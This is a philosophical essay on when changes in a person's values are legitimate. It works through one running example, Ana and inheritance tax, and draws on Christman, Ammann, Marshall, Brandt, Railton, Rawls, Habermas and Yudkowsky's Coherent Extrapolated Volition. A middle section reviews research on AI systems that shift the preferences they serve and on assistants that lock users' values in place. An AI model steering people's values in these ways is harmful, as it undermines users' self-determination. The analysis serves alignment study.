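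John Christman's test depends on the person's own view of how she changed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he holds that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. He later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the value after reflecting on how it had formed. To apply either version, we describe the process to her and see whether she rejects it.

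Nora Ammann proposes self-determination as the test of what she calls legitimate value change. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he has missed something in the music, so he listens attentively for weeks and eventually loves it. In another, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to make her love it too. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, and that the difference lies in how they came to love jazz. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so, even if she went along freely at first. Legitimacy can come in degrees. In a third case, a recommendation algorithm shows Finley videos until Finley is obsessed with jazz, and Ammann counts this as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

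A fourth test requires the person to approve of the change beforehand, understanding roughly how she would change, and to approve of it again afterwards. Later approval alone would be too easy to get, since Elsa may be grateful to the cult, and earlier approval alone would allow changes that the person bitterly regrets. Requiring both rules out these cases, but it also gives the earlier self the veto that Yudkowsky thought would have prevented most moral progress.

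These tests can conflict even without politics. Suppose a gambler checks himself into a clinic that will not let him leave for a month, knowing that he will beg to. He wants to lose his taste for gambling, and afterwards he is glad he has. He endorses the change before and after, but for most of the month he cannot stop it. Similarly, Yudkowsky would willingly take a pill to repair damaged concern for others, and the pill would bypass his judgement with his consent. In reply to a reader, Ammann accepted this kind of drawback in her own criterion. It would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thought that giving it up would risk much worse.

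### Five influences on Ana

Suppose Ana has undergone a lasting change in how she weighs equal chances against family property. Any of five things might have caused it. She might have read the true statistic that half of her country's wealth comes from inheritance. A canvasser might have described leaving school at sixteen to support her family while the boy next door inherited two houses. Ana might have heard opponents of the tax call it a "death tax" for years. Her party might have endorsed the tax. Or she might have spent six months in a campaign for equality, attending its weekly meetings and making most of her friends there.

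| Influence | No bypassing (Mele) | She would not reject the process (Christman) | Self-determination (Ammann) | Endorsement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statistic | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Probably passes |
| Personal story | Unclear | Depends on what she learns about the canvasser | Partly passes | Unclear before, passes after |
| "Death tax" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails before |
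| Party's endorsement | Depends on why it moves her | Probably passes | Mostly passes | Probably passes |
| Months in a movement | Unclear | Passes if she can still reflect freely | Passes at first, then less clearly | Fails before, passes after |

The statistic and the label are the easiest cases to judge. Ana can check the statistic and ask what it leaves out. She did not go looking for it, as Daniel did for jazz, but this hardly seems to matter. That suggests that being able to stop and correct a process is more important than having started it. The label gives her nothing to check. If she learned that the word "death" had made her care less about equal chances, she would probably be annoyed, and she could not have stopped an effect she had not noticed. If a label merely reminded her of something she cares about, such as a grieving family's distress, the case would be harder to judge.

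The personal story is harder to classify because it works partly by being vivid. Bernard Williams counted vivid imagination as part of deliberation, and the canvasser may have helped Ana appreciate something she already knew. But an equally vivid story about a family losing its farm might have moved her the other way. Whether the story informed her judgement or overrode it depends on what she would have thought with both stories in mind, which we can't tell from how strongly she reacted to the one she heard.

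The verdict on Christman's test also depends on which true description of the process we give. Ana will not object if we tell her that a woman described her own childhood, but she may if we add that a campaign trained the woman to use stories because they make people less critical. Christman could require the full description, but almost any process sounds unattractive when described in enough detail. For example, people might feel uneasy about their love for their children after a long enough account of the hormones involved.

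Ana may change her view because she treats her party's backing as evidence, or because she feels social pressure to agree. She uses her judgement as usual in the first case, but perhaps not in the second. A loyal member might endorse both kinds of influence. She might say in advance that she wants to stand with her party on tax, and be content when she later finds that her priorities have shifted to match. So a change can pass the endorsement test and still bypass her judgement. We will accept her endorsement if we think people have authority over how their own values form, but if we respect values because of the thinking behind them, we will want to know why the party moved her.

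The movement is the closest of the five to a conversion. Ana hears arguments at every meeting and can assess each of them, but the company she keeps affects which arguments she hears and whose disapproval she minds. She is free to leave, though with each month that passes she would lose more friends by leaving. At the start she would have been dismayed to learn that she would come to see her concern for family property as selfish, but now she is glad that she does. She resembles Daniel if she joined because she suspected she was missing something about equality, but is more like Finley if she joined for the company.

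Christman requires that nothing has inhibited Ana's reflection, but her old and new friends disagree about whether the movement has done so. Ana can't settle it by reflecting, because she would be using the judgement in question. Her old friends can't easily settle it either, since they would think her judgement impaired even if she had simply discovered that they were wrong. The endorsement test avoids this problem by also consulting her earlier self, but it then rejects the change even if every argument she heard was sound. Her answers may also be unsteady, like those of the people choosing between kidney patients.

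### Whether persuasion is disrespectful

All four tests concern the person who changes, but we can also ask how the persuader treated her. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Colin Marshall argues that trying to change a person's political beliefs often involves treating her with some disrespect, even when the persuader gives reasons. "Prima facie" means that the disrespect is there unless something removes it. Marshall does not conclude that people should stop persuading each other, and he says he favours persuasion.

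Marshall's argument applies to beliefs with two features. The person maintains them largely for personal reasons that are not evidence for their truth, such as keeping her place in a community, and she or the people around her take her holding them as a sign that she reasons well. Marshall thinks many political beliefs have both features, although he admits the evidence is incomplete.

Suppose Ana opposes the tax partly because everyone in her farming village does, and she is proud of having thought it through. Marshall would say that her friend has three options. He can ignore how her opposition helps her belong, which is insensitive because he interferes with something she is doing for an acceptable purpose. He can tell her that she mainly wants to fit in with her neighbours, which is uncivil because it attacks her view of herself as a good reasoner. Or he can quietly shape what he says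 around her need to belong. This is kinder and often more effective, but Marshall considers it manipulative because the friend uses that need to steer her and has to hide what he is doing.

Marshall's main example of manipulation is a kind of canvassing that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have studied. Canvassers listen without judging, tell a story about someone from a vulnerable group or ask voters to recall being treated badly, and encourage voters to draw conclusions. Conversations of about ten minutes slightly reduced hostility towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants for months. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to people arguing back less against stories than against arguments. Marshall objects that the canvassers seem open-minded although they aim for a particular conclusion, and that they approach voters as psychological subjects rather than fellow reasoners. He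 accepts that protecting vulnerable people may justify the technique, but thinks voters who discovered it would have some reason to resent it.

One objection is that people who agree to talk about politics have consented to persuasion, but Marshall replies that they seldom know what they have agreed to. He imagines a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention and invites you to try to stop him. Despite the invitation and the harm the trip may do, it isn't obvious that you may hide his car keys, and you might owe him an apology if you did. Similarly, someone who invites others to change her mind may not realise that she could lose her community as a result.

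Other philosophers think that respect counts in favour of persuasion. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that mutual respect requires people to engage with those they disagree with, and Matthew Ferkany argues that refusing to argue can also be disrespectful. Marshall agrees that avoiding an argument can coddle someone, and claims that arguing and not arguing may each leave something to apologise for. He also suggests talking without trying to change anyone's mind, as the blues musician Daryl Davis did when he set out to understand a Ku Klux Klan leader. The leader left the Klan after years of conversation.

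Marshall's notion of agency may be too wide for his argument. It covers any activity with an aim, including scratching an itch, so almost any unwelcome correction interferes with it. His charge of manipulation also seems weaker between friends. If Ana's friend spoke gently about farms because he knew what they meant to her, he could probably tell her so without embarrassing either of them. Marshall says that a trusting relationship may be the best protection against incivility, and it also seems to remove much of the need for concealment.

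Even if Marshall is right, his argument does not show whether Ana's new values deserve respect. Her friend might owe her an apology for being tactless, even though she accepted his argument for good reasons and would accept it again. Finley's obsession with jazz, by contrast, may have come from an algorithm that nobody designed with jazz in mind. Perhaps no persuader treated Finley disrespectfully, but we could still doubt that the change was legitimate.

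### Systems that shape the preferences they serve

Some AI researchers now need a test of this kind, because systems that try to satisfy people's preferences can also change those preferences. Ammann calls this the Value Change Problem. Some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can influence which ones occur. Designers can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

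In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled the problem mathematically by treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that a system's actions can change. As Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment*, this showed that existing methods implicitly choose which preferences to favour. A system that learns by imitating people favours the preferences they had when demonstrating, while one trained on their feedback tends to favour the preferences they have after interacting with it. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows a system to take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to all the preferences in question.

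This rule resembles requiring endorsement both before and after a change. A system that followed it could not help Ana bring in the inheritance tax, even once she supported it, because by her earlier preferences the tax would be worse than doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect that such a system would often recommend doing nothing, since that always satisfies the rule.

They propose five constraints instead. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and at the end she should endorse the whole course of events. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, and it should not increase factual errors that affect them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

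Requiring endorsement at the end would not by itself rule out Elsa's cult, but the limit on influence might. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at each time with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose a system moves Ana's value for fairness from 10 to 13, then 16, then 19, while under the baseline it would have stayed at 10. The gaps are 3, 6 and 9, which sum to 18. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on each gap as a limit on the speed of change. But since their formula measures distance from the baseline, a cap of 5 would block the second step even though each step is only 3. Such a cap would stop a persuader from leading Ana anywhere he liked through a series of changes that she approved one at a time.

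However, the limit applies equally to a sound argument and a trick that move her the same distance. The rule about factual errors only partly makes up for this, because it doesn't cover moral disagreement, and someone can say "death tax" without making a false claim. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, since the gaps are all zero if a human friend's arguments would have taken Ana to 19 anyway. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the baseline, the caps and the way to measure distance, which they say involve moral commitments, so others have to decide what the test permits.

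Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, are more concerned with legitimate changes that a system prevents. In their model, each person has an assistant that learns her values from her past and pulls her back towards them. Meanwhile, the values that would suit her social environment best keep moving. If they move at a steady speed v in one direction, she ends up trailing them by

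Lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where w is how readily she learns from her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. With the default values of 0.1 for both α and λ, the lag is twice what it would be without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in. Because the assistant still agrees with her, she keeps trusting it.

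The model includes no test of whether a change in values is legitimate. It measures how well people's values fit an environment for which the researchers assume a best set of values, and they say they make no prescriptive ethical claims. A cult that moved Elsa towards those values would improve her score. Someone who resisted as their society became cruel would count as badly adapted, although the researchers acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that weakens its pull when a person's values are far from the best ones, but somebody building one for Ana would first have to tell it the right view of inheritance.

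## Which arguments the idealised-preference theories let in

An assistant that must know the right view of inheritance before it can help Ana is no use to her while she is still looking for that view. Idealised-preference theories avoid this problem by describing only the conditions under which she would form her view and letting her own reactions determine it. But those conditions include what she may learn and hear. Some philosophers would allow her only facts, while others would add moral arguments, or opponents who reply to her.

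### Facts and nothing else

Richard Brandt set the strictest limits on which arguments count. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed that we ask whether it is rational to desire something instead of whether it is good. A desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt took this from real therapies that change behaviour partly by making patients think about facts, and he kept only that part. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, evaluative language, reward or punishment, or by artificially inducing a feeling such as relaxation.

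Brandt excluded these influences because each could introduce somebody else's values. If Ana dropped her opposition to the tax after a therapist she admired called that opposition selfish, we could not tell whether she was responding to the facts or to his disapproval. Under Brandt's rules, her friend could tell her about the exemption for farms and show her what it is like to grow up expecting no inheritance. He could also point out that she cares about children's prospects, since that is a fact about her. But he could not call the tax fair or appeal to her party's prestige.

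Her values can change under these rules. Brandt applied his test to things people want for their own sake, and thought vivid information could create such desires as well as remove them. Ben might come to care about the birds by watching a film of how they live, without anyone asking him about dogs.

Velleman (1988) recounts one of Brandt's examples, in which a Harvard professor is offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that he ask himself whether, after cognitive psychotherapy, he would prefer the new job. This seems sensible if he mainly needs to know what life in Los Angeles would be like. The method is less useful to someone who knows the facts but can't decide what matters more.

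Brandt's definition also counts some strange desires as rational. He admitted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no information would remove them, and that his definition makes these rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. It would mean that a man who eats compulsively although he knows the danger has a rational desire to eat, and that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job has a rational desire to drink. Brandt could reply that by "rational" he means only "not irrational". Sennett suggests that we could instead call a desire non-rational if cognitive psychotherapy has no effect on it. That seems the better description of Ana's concern for family property if she absorbed it as a small child and no fact would change it. But it means that the method can't be used to assess many of the values people disagree about in politics.

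*A Theory of the Good and the Right* may also be less neutral than Brandt intended. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, finds that it assumes thinking is better than intuition or emotion, and self-scrutiny better than spontaneity. The chapter does not criticise him for this, because any rational discussion requires such assumptions. Still, it means Brandt had to judge which influences were respectable, as Yudkowsky later did when he approved of facts and disapproved of pills.

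### A fully informed adviser

Peter Railton's theory has fewer restrictions. He defines a person's good, in a passage that Loeb (1995) quotes, as what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. In Railton's best-known example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

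The informed Lonnie acts as an adviser, so his wants for himself do not matter directly. This is useful because information changes what a person needs. A fully informed Ana would have no reason to read a book about taxation, but she might well want the actual Ana to read one. Railton relied on information because he thought a person's good must be able to appeal to her, even though her present wants may rest on ignorance.

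Railton's definition doesn't specify who supplies the information or how, and it contains nothing like Brandt's ban on evaluative language. Full information about Ana's circumstances would presumably include every argument anyone has made about inheritance, and which of them would persuade her. She could know that an argument would persuade her without being persuaded by it, but she could hardly understand it fully and vividly without, in effect, hearing it. Moral arguments therefore reach the adviser as part of the information, and Railton's definition leaves open how they affect her.

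### Arguments, and people who argue back

John Rawls openly allowed moral arguments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a person who goes back and forth between general principles and her judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium. She begins with her considered judgements, which exclude any she made while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain. In the narrow version, she looks for principles that match what she already thinks and makes only small corrections. In the wide version, she considers every conception of justice she might plausibly accept, together with the philosophical arguments for each. Rawls thought her sense of justice might then change radically.

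Rawls thought moral philosophy should be concerned with the wide version. The narrow version would give Ana a tidier statement of her opinions but would not show whether she would keep them if she knew the alternatives. He doubted that anyone could consider every conception of justice, so in practice we have to study those that philosophers have already proposed and any others we can think of. His account of a person's own good was more restrictive and closer to Brandt's and Railton's, because he tied it to the plan of life she would choose after reflecting carefully on the relevant facts.

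Jürgen Habermas objected that nobody can settle moral questions by reflecting on their own. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as participants in a practical discussion. Anyone able to speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them, and only the better argument should sway the participants.

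Habermas thought Ana should take part in the discussion because other people would otherwise misrepresent her interests. But she also needs other people, because she understands her interests through ideas she shares with her culture, such as what it means to earn something or to provide for a family. Others must be free to criticise these ideas. They can tell Ana that she has misunderstood what she needs, which nobody in Brandt's procedure could do. Habermas also wanted discussions to be real wherever possible, not just imagined.

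| | What Ana may encounter | Who presents it | What is kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Relevant facts and logic, vividly and repeatedly | Nobody whose standing or approval could sway her | Prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, induced feelings |
| Railton | Everything about herself and her circumstances | Not specified | Mistakes in thinking and in choosing means |
| Rawls | Conceptions of justice and the arguments for them | In practice, mostly philosophers | Judgements made in fear or for gain |
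| Habermas | Any claim or question, including criticism of how she sees her needs | Everyone affected | Coercion and exclusion |

These theories answer different questions, since Railton was defining a person's good and Habermas the validity of norms. The order also applies only to argument, because people in one of Habermas's discussions may know far fewer facts than Railton's adviser.

Brandt would exclude the friend's remark about Ana's party in advance, as an appeal to prestige. Habermas would let the friend make it, and expect Ana or somebody else to ask why the party's view should count. His approach depends on people noticing bad influences and objecting to them. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that they will, since people hardly noticed when a persuader made false claims. However, those conversations were short, and nobody else was there to object.

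### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a case that any of these theories could handle. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. If we gave him box A, we would be doing what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky explains in several ways what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted the box with the diamond all along. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. For Fred these explanations amount to much the same thing, but in other cases, such as Elsa's, a person may be satisfied afterwards with something she had never wanted.

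Fred's volition is much harder to work out on other questions. Yudkowsky asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. His answers might depend on how those years went. But even now he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

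Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people had changed in four ways. The first two are that they "knew more" and "thought faster". Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky also covers thinking better, would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would prefer a much simpler method if he thought for another week.

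The third change is that people become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he wants to stop Steve hurting others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified to have wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

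The fourth change is that people "had grown up farther together". The remaining clauses concern how the AI should use the results. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support each other, and leave options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. People's own wishes should also determine which of their desires the extrapolation includes and whether to replace the procedure.

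### Growing up together

Yudkowsky deliberately includes social influence in the fourth clause. In any likely future Ana would be talking to other people, so he doesn't want to know what she would think after making all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He also hopes to capture the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", meaning the ways people make each other kinder by passing on ideas.

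He adds that people's extrapolated volition may judge some of these processes not worth extrapolating. For example, the extrapolation need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. This filter is like Brandt's, except that Yudkowsky lets people themselves decide what it removes. But their decision may depend on whether they make it before or after the influence has affected them. Someone who has watched the show for years may think it worth watching, while someone who has never seen it may underrate it.

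Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem later in the paper, in reply to a reader who wanted the AI to give more weight to wise people. He says we can ask which definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, but not which she would choose if she were wiser, because we would need the definition first. We can then ask this slightly wiser person for her definition, and so on. Applied to influences, this would mean using the least disputed improvements first and letting the improved person judge the rest.

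This is probably the best available order, but somebody still has to say what the first improvements are. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, concedes that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky doesn't promise that growing up together would make people better. He sees a real possibility that only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice, and that the other four-fifths might vote to exclude this minority or to ensure that its members also grew up selfish. He still refuses to alter the procedure to prevent this, because a programmer who kept adjusting it until it gave the right answer would be deciding for everyone else.

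### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in an extrapolation, using terms he calls ad hoc. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when there is only a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle means her wishes contradict each other; for example, she might not want the banana if she got it, but complain if she didn't. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self and how firm the steps leading to it were.

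A volition is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it to her. It is at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument before the result became "massively obvious in retrospect", and at a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. Ana's support for the tax is a short-distance volition if the exemption for farms is enough to persuade her, and a medium-distance one if she would support the tax only after a year of reading about inequality.

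Under the paper's rules, the further an extrapolation is from a person's present views, the less an AI may act on it. The limit is stricter when the extrapolation recommends a specific action than when it warns against one. In Yudkowsky's example, people's distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. The AI should probably not fill people's lives with cheesecake because of this, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

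Distance is useful because it treats the authority of an extrapolated view as a matter of degree. But it measures how difficult a view would be to explain, not whether the person was right to adopt it. Ana's months in the movement could give her an outlook that required long education and argument and then seemed obvious in retrospect, but so could joining a cult. By this measure, the two changes might be equally far from where she started.

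Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for people. In everyday life, he says, someone who wants to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. People are bad at predicting what others would want, and too inclined to interfere for others' own good. He notes that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as for parents and children.

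He thinks different precautions apply to something as powerful as a genie, because a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it when he insisted would be hardly better than a murderer. The rule would then apply to Ana's friend because he is unreliable and might be meddling, so a perfect predictor with good motives could ignore it. But Ana may also think she is entitled to make up her own mind. If so, a more accurate prediction does not make it permissible to act on a view she rejects.

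At the start of the paper, Yudkowsky says he expected it to stay current until late June 2004, but a new insight made parts of it obsolete after two days. He had confused a starting procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a good world to live in. He now thought that the rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts belonged mainly in the description, because they could make it too hard for people to replace whatever the programmers had chosen. He left the original text in place and said he might abandon the whole proposal in 2005. The rules about cheesecake are therefore better evidence of his thinking at the time than of his final proposal.

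### Moral growth and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky is clearer in the second half of the paper that the extrapolation includes arguments about morality, human emotions, the ideas people debate with each other, and everything else that changes their choices. He describes an idealised version in which we would give someone new knowledge, have her think for a year, and see what her opinions were after she had grown up for fifty years.

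Yudkowsky wants to include all this because of moral growth. Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and something that seems harmless today may horrify people in the future as slavery horrifies us. He wants to extrapolate far enough to discover what it is. Facts alone might not be enough, since many people who defended slavery had seen it every day.

Arbital lists considering more arguments and assessing their validity as one of three directions for extrapolating a person's volition, along with knowing more and understanding oneself better. In one example, a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could persuade someone to give up his desire for revenge on the Capulet family. That argument is largely about consequences, so it might change his beliefs but not his values. If a conversation instead convinced him that revenge is wrong even when it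 does no further harm, it would be harder to say that it had extrapolated his volition.

The extrapolated people in Yudkowsky's proposal hear arguments, but he doesn't want the AI to argue with real people. He guesses that doing so, or even showing them its reasoning, would hurt them, because they should invent their own philosophies. This protects Ana from the AI's persuasion, but it also means that she never hears the arguments that changed her extrapolated self and can't object to them, as she could in the kind of discussion Habermas described. Yudkowsky does say that the result of the extrapolation would have no moral authority over her and that nobody would have to adopt it as an opinion.

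As a safeguard, he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is unsure whether this is wise because, he argues, if Americans from 1800 could have seen America in 2000, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He therefore lets the programmers stop the process but not direct it. A judge who saw something repellent would have to decide whether people's values had improved on his own or whether people had talked each other into something terrible, and he might not be able to tell from the outcome alone.

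### Whether facts have a neutral presentation

Brandt hoped to avoid this kind of problem by restricting people to facts. Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and that what a person ends up wanting may depend on the presentation. We could tell Ana that half of her country's wealth is inherited, draw her a chart, or show her a film about two neighbouring children, one of whom will inherit a house. All three could be accurate, and Brandt's requirement that information be as vivid as possible doesn't pick out one of them, since different presentations can be vivid in different ways. If they would leave Ana with different desires, there is no single answer to what she would want after cognitive psychotherapy. And if somebody chooses the presentation for her, that choice may let in the values that Brandt wanted to exclude.

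One reply is to show her several presentations, including one from the side of a family losing its farm, so that she could notice when her view depended on a single one. But we would still need to decide how many to include and how long to spend on each. Another reply is to rule out misleading presentations, such as a film about two very unusual children. Even then, two fair and representative films might still move her differently.

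The objection is most damaging to Brandt, who barred evaluative language in the hope that the facts could be separated from anyone's values. It is less damaging to Rawls and Habermas, who expect people to meet rival descriptions of the same thing and argue about which is better. But their theories then have to allow for the persuasive power of those arguments.

### Whether the informed person can speak for Ana

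David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised the idea of a fully informed adviser. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that an adviser who compares possible lives needs to know what each is like from the inside, which may be impossible for someone who also knows all the others. For example, nobody who remembers many other ways of living can experience the life of an Amish person who has known only one. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that we could trust her judgement afterwards. She might even see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a life was not worth living.

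In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati adds that a person may need a different character to appreciate all this information. To know what some lives are like, she has to be sensitive in certain ways, and these traits would change what she cares about. The fully informed Ana might therefore be so different that the actual Ana would have no particular reason to take her advice.

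Railton's distinction between wanting and advising is a partial answer. A doctor who never drinks can give good advice to someone who does, and an informed Ana could take account of what the actual Ana is like. But the informed Ana would still use her new values to decide what would be good for the actual Ana. If she had come to think family property unimportant, she might advise the actual Ana to care about it less.

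Carlsmith takes this further by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the original Carlsmith can't understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything he cares about. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer would be to give little weight to the recommendations of such a distant self. That is sensible, but it means that a person's most informed self is not always her best representative, so we need another basis for deciding how far to idealise her preferences.

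### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked for such a reason in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust someone with a good watch and good eyesight to tell us the time because these help her get it right. The time doesn't depend on what she says. An idealised-preference theorist can't say the same about Ana, since on his view there is no independent value for better conditions to help her detect. He could say that idealising her first gives more plausible results, but that would be ad hoc unless he could also explain why.

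Sobel's explanation in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) is that what matters is how a person responds to a thing as it really is, which requires an accurate idea of it. Fred wants what he thinks is in box A, so we learn little from his request about how he would respond to what is actually there. On this view, information ensures that Fred's attitude is about the right object, rather than helping him track an independent value.

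This seems a good reason to correct Fred, and perhaps to show Denny the lives that he could save. It's a much weaker reason to let Ana hear moral arguments. Suppose she knows exactly what the tax does and to whom, and a philosopher then persuades her that nobody deserves an inheritance. He has given her a more accurate idea of the tax only if there is already a truth about what people deserve. A defender could instead say that arguments count because people treat them as relevant whenever they deliberate. But when people argue about fairness, they usually seem to be trying to get something right, and the theory says they can't be doing that unless the standard comes from their own attitudes.

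### Choosing an adviser

Carlsmith concludes that idealised values cannot serve as a privileged standard. He considers three ways to pick the right idealisation procedure. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, and the most promising candidate is full information. But full information doesn't settle conflicts between her ends, and if we add that she should be calm or empathetic, we bring in our own values. The second is to use the procedure she now prefers, but she may have no consistent preference, and she could be as wrong about procedures as about the tax. The third is to use the procedure her idealised self would prefer, but nearly any procedure could pass that test. For example, brainwashing that made her love paperclips might also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

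He also considers a direct test for illegitimate persuasion. If a speaker could convince people of anything, we might discount his influence because it doesn't depend on what he says. But people's attachments to their families and home towns are similar, since they would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. And some dangerous messages might work because of their content, like the novel that turns altruists into egoists.

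One reply is that the choice of procedure won't matter if most procedures lead to the same values. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that even partial agreement would be useful. For example, hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers, and thinks he must partly create his values by choosing which advisers to trust. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self.

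This is attractive as advice to someone thinking about her own life, but it gives less guidance to anyone acting on another person's behalf. Ana can listen to several imagined versions of herself and decide which to follow. An official or an AI can't make that choice for her and then claim only to have discovered what she wants. Either could act where nearly all the versions agree, but the versions probably wouldn't agree on inheritance tax.

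### Growth or persuasion

A procedure that bars moral argument, as Brandt's does, would correct people's mistakes about the world but leave out much of what we now regard as moral growth. Some slave-owners would have changed their minds after vividly imagining the lives of the people they owned. Others knew those lives well and felt no sympathy. If they had learned their contempt early and firmly enough, it would count as rational under Brandt's method, and the procedure would not allow anyone to tell them that it was unjust.

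If the designer admits moral argument, the slave-owner may hear the arguments he needs to hear, but Ana may also encounter the canvasser's story, the redefined word "fairness" and the novel that makes people selfish. To keep out the bad arguments, the designer again has to choose whether to judge them by his own standard or by Ana's present one. He can't rely on her later judgement, because the arguments he was worried about may have produced it.

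The theorist could try admitting only arguments that point out an inconsistency, since these seem to add nothing of his own. But, as Ben's case showed, such arguments leave open which way a person should change, so something else has to decide that.

A better compromise might let in any argument, provided that Ana also hears the best replies to it. No single persuader could then control what she heard, and she could use one side's arguments to find weaknesses in the other's. She would still need time to consider both sides, and somebody would have to decide which replies were the best. Her friend could follow this rule by bringing a farmer along that evening, though Ana's view afterwards might still depend on which of them spoke first.

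## Whether persuasion today changes what extrapolation finds

If Ana's view of the tax depends on whether her friend or the farmer speaks first, it may also depend on who spoke to her last year. An extrapolation has to start from Ana as she is on a particular day, after canvassers, advertisers and her party have had years to influence her. Their influence might disappear during the extrapolation, or it might decide the result.

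We can write down the condition under which it disappears. Let v be Ana's state before a campaign, T(v) her state after it, and E the extrapolation, which takes a state and returns idealised preferences. The campaign makes no difference to the result when

E(T(v)) = E(v)

This notation doesn't come from the literature. If the condition held for every campaign, persuading people beforehand couldn't change the result, so nobody would need to protect them from persuasion for the sake of the result.

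A procedure can meet the condition and still be useless. One that returned "abolish the tax" for everybody would meet it, because its output wouldn't depend on Ana at all. A good procedure has to depend on what Ana cares about but not on how campaigners have influenced her. This is difficult because other people have influenced most of what she cares about.

### Mistakes about means

Extrapolation can most easily cancel the effect of a campaign that changes only factual beliefs. If the campaign lies to Ana about farm closures, full information corrects her false belief, and if it tells her something true, she would have learned it during the extrapolation anyway.

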